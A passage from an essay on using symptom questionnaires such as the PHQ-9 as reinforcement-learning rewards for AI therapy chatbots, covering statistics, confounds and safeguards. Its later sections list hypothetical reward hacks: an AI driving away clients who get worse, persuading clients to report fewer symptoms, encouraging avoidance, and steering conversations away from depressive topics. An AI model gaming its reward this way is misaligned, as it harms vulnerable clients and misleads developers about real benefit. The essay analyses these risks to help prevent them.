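The companies' own documents do not describe using symptom scores as a reward. Slingshot AI writes in *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* that Ash uses reinforcement learning on "immediate and longer-term" signals from the conversation, but does not name a questionnaire. The longer-term signals could include changes in symptoms, but they could equally be whether a user comes back.

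SonderMind, a company with a network of human therapists, trains its AI companion on techniques from past therapy sessions, with personal details removed. *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (Reed and Clarke, 2026) describes how another model then evaluates the companion's conversations with simulated users. Reed and Clarke want the companion to disagree with people when necessary, but they define "micro-failures" as replies that cause "short-term distress, discomfort, or other negative effects". Their examples are real mistakes, such as suggesting to an anxious user that she has a personality disorder. Taken literally, though, the definition would also cover inviting a frightened client to ride a bus.

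### How many clients a comparison needs

Suppose a developer does want to use the PHQ-9, and has two versions of an AI therapist, one of which lowers scores by 1 point more than the other. The number of users needed for each version is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. Final scores among Ash's users had a standard deviation of about 6, so detecting a one-point difference requires n = 2 × 7.84 × 36 / 1, or about 565 users for each version. Detecting half a point takes four times as many, about 2,260.

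If only 52 percent of users answer the last questionnaire, as with Ash, the developer has to start with nearly 1,100 users for each version. Adjusting for clients' starting scores, if these correlate at 0.5 with the final scores, cuts the 565 by a quarter, to about 424. Trials of chatbots are often much smaller. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial of Woebot with and without generative AI, with about 80 people in each group. That was enough for a first look at safety, but the trial could reliably detect a difference in depression only if it was about 2.7 points or more.

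Training involves many more comparisons than this. TherapyGym could compare several conversations with the same simulated patient, but a real client can go through a course of therapy only once, so the developer has to compare that client with other people. Their jobs, marriages and illnesses affect their symptom scores far more than a slightly better reply does.

### Crediting one reply out of hundreds

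Ash's users exchanged 633 messages on average, of which perhaps 300 were replies from the AI. Suppose those 300 replies together explain 10 percent of the variation in final PHQ-9 scores, each contributing equally. One reply then explains 1/3,000 of the variation, and the developer would need around 23,500 clients to detect its effect. About 24 percent of Ash's users were also in psychotherapy and 36 percent were taking psychiatric medication. Some of their progress is due to those treatments, which makes the effect of a single reply even harder to detect.

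This is close to a worst case, because training can pool similar replies. Pooling might show that clients invited to face a fear generally do better, even without identifying which invitation helped. It would still be hard to detect when an invitation came too early, because that depends on the particular client and there are fewer similar cases to pool.

Reinforcement learning in intensive care also has a delayed reward, because survival is known only at the end of a hospital stay. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards changes in a patient's condition during the stay. An AI therapist could similarly be rewarded every two weeks for the fall in a client's PHQ-9 score since the last questionnaire. If the scores are 18, 20, 15 and 10, the rewards are −2, 5 and 5, which add up to the overall fall of 8.

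Because the changes add up to the overall fall, an early setback in exposure therapy doesn't reduce the total reward if the client stays and recovers. The AI also gains nothing by making her worse so that she can improve again, or by keeping her half-cured, since an unchanged score gives a reward of zero. This holds only if training counts all the later rewards. An AI that considered just the next two weeks would avoid the early setback because its reward is −2.

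### Scores that fall without any help

People tend to download a therapy app when they feel bad. Suppose a man's PHQ-9 score averages 11 over the year and varies between 7 and 15. If he signs up in a week when he scores 15, his score a month later will probably be nearer 11, whatever the chatbot does. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

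The waiting lists give some idea of how much this and natural recovery matter. Scores fell by 2.63 points in four weeks among people waiting for Therabot, and by 2.59 points in twelve weeks among patients on a waiting list without Wysa. If Ash's users would have improved by a similar amount without it, about half of their 5.3-point fall was not due to Ash.

Regression to the mean can also make a chatbot seem especially effective for severe cases. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes a two-week pilot at Spring Health with 125 paid users and no comparison group. Depression scores fell by 0.32 standard deviations on average, but by an estimated 0.84 for people who started at 15 on an eight-item version of the PHQ-9. The chatbot may have helped these people more, but the same pattern could appear if it had helped nobody, because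 high first scores tend to fall further by chance.

Filling in a questionnaire repeatedly may lower scores too. In three studies with 5,285 people, *Bias in Self-Reports* (Efendic, 2022) found that people reported more bad moods and symptoms the first time than later. However, *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* reanalyzed seven studies that asked people about their feelings in daily life and found little evidence that first reports were consistently higher. Mood at one moment differs from symptoms over two weeks, so both findings could be right. To be cautious, a developer could have clients fill in the questionnaire twice before therapy starts and ignore the first set of answers.

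Random assignment deals with all of these problems when a developer compares two versions, because scores drift down equally in both. Missing answers are harder to handle, because the AI can influence who stops answering. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people whose depression does not improve stop filling in the PHQ-9 sooner.

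Ash's result depends heavily on the 145 users who did not answer at week ten. If they were still at the starting average of 15.5, the average for all 305 would be (160 × 10.2 + 145 × 15.5) / 305 = 12.7, a fall of 2.8 points instead of 5.3. That is about the same as the fall on the waiting lists. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because Hull's team found no significant difference between the last recorded scores of people who kept answering and those who stopped. But the team could not see what happened after people stopped answering.

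### Raising the reward without helping

An AI trained to improve symptom scores would have some of the same incentives as a health service with a recovery target, and it would also talk to the client for hours before she filled in the form. Related behavior exists, but no published work describes an AI therapist that has learned to exploit a PHQ-9 or GAD-7 reward, so the last column of the table is speculation.

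| Way to raise the reward | Observed | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping easy users | Half of Ash's users improved and half did not | The AI gives more attention to people likely to improve |
| Losing people who get worse | People who do not improve stop answering sooner | The AI drives them away |
| Influencing answers | Chatbots that learned from thumbs-up ratings manipulated simulated users | The AI persuades clients to report fewer symptoms |
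| Encouraging avoidance | Chatbots often reassure people who seek certainty | The AI advises a client to give up whatever makes her anxious |
| Choosing the moment | Nothing comparable | The AI asks for answers after a good week |

Survivor bias can distort symptom scores as much as session ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 clients improve by 6 points and 40 get worse by 2, for an average improvement of 2.8. If 20 of those who got worse stop answering, the average improvement among the rest is 4.0. That 1.2-point increase is larger than the difference that took 565 users per version to detect.

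Influence on answers is the hardest of these to recognize, because good therapy also changes how people judge their feelings. A therapist who teaches a client that a pounding heart is harmless will lower her GAD-7 score legitimately, because the same heartbeat now bothers her less. An AI could get the same lower score by telling her every day that she is doing much better than she thinks. The score wouldn't show which had happened, but she would probably find out the next time she did something that had made her anxious, such as riding a bus.

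Avoidance might tempt the AI most, because it needs no deception. A client who has given up buses can honestly report less anxiety.

### Ways to make the reward harder to cheat

A later questionnaire would detect some of this, since the calm that comes from avoidance may not last. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was nearly the same three months after treatment as at the end, 2.08 points on anxiety and 1.79 on depression, which is evidence against a purely temporary effect. But later scores are missing for more people and depend more on outside events. Xu and colleagues chose survival to discharge over survival at 90 days for this reason, arguing that an AI penalized for deaths long after discharge might learn not to send patients home. An AI therapist penalized for every relapse could similarly learn to avoid clients who are likely to relapse. The developer may also have replaced the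 model by the time a one-year result arrives.

Interviewers who don't know which version of the AI a client used could ask for specifics, such as when she last took a bus and what she did when her heart started pounding. Vague encouragement from the AI would affect those answers less than it would affect questionnaire ratings. Half-hour interviews with 565 clients for each of two versions would take 565 hours, which is practical for one important comparison but not for training on thousands of replies.

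Measures of functioning cover what clients do as well as how they feel. Ash's users reported spending time with someone from outside their household 1.4 times a week at first and 2.1 times at week ten. If the AI's reward depends on such counts, avoidance will lower it, because a client who stays at home to keep calm will see fewer people. The counts are still self-reports, and they suit some problems better than others. A woman with panic disorder can count bus rides, but someone whose depression mainly takes the form of guilt may have little to count.

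A developer could handle missing answers by counting everyone who leaves as unchanged, but then the AI would get no reward for clients who leave because they have recovered. A better option is to pay a random sample of the people who left to answer, and use their answers to estimate the rest. Payment can work well over short periods. Spring Health's pilot offered up to $275 and kept 95 percent of its participants for two weeks.

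#### Reading symptoms from the conversation

Tieleman's team at Slingshot AI proposes estimating missing PHQ-9 scores from what people tell the chatbot. They trained a model on Ash users' first week of conversation and the scores those users had reported beforehand, then tested it on 422 other users. Its estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.67 and were off by 4 points on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average score for everyone would have been off by about 5 points.

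The model's estimates also skew toward the middle, because most of the people in its training data had at least moderate depression. It correctly classified only 1 of the 29 users with minimal symptoms, and its estimates for this group were off by 6.4 points on average. If these estimates were used as a reward, they would often fail to reflect a client's recovery. The team also hasn't shown that the model can track changes in one person, since it predicts a single score from before treatment.

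Some of the error lies in the questionnaires. A second AI judged that 10 percent of the conversations contradicted the score, and 7 percent of users had given the same answer to every item. A conversation can therefore reveal that a client filled in the form carelessly. But the AI therapist can influence the conversation. If it were rewarded for low estimates of depression, it could steer clients away from talking about sleep or hopelessness, which could lower the estimate even if the client never filled in a form. The researchers propose using their model to monitor depression rather than as a reward, and it is much safer in that role.

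### Long-term rewards and manipulation

An AI can learn from a PHQ-9 score taken three months later only if training rewards its replies for their later effects, which myopic training is designed not to do. Training on the final score rewards anything the AI does over 300 replies that lowers the score, including slowly teaching the client to expect less of life and therefore report fewer problems.

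The remedies above each block a known trick, whereas myopic training removes the reward for multi-step tricks in general, including unanticipated ones. Switching to delayed scores lets the AI learn that a frightening month of therapy was worth it, but the developer loses that protection and has to rely on noticing manipulation in time.

A less risky way to use the scores is to train the AI on an overseer's approval, give two finished versions to randomly chosen clients, and keep the version whose clients have lower symptom scores months later. This still selects for whatever lowers the score, as Krueger's experiments with an outer selection procedure suggest. But manipulation has far fewer chances to emerge when a developer chooses between two versions a few times a year than when the model is adjusted after every conversation. The questionnaire couldn't support many more comparisons anyway,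 since detecting a 1-point difference takes more than a thousand clients.
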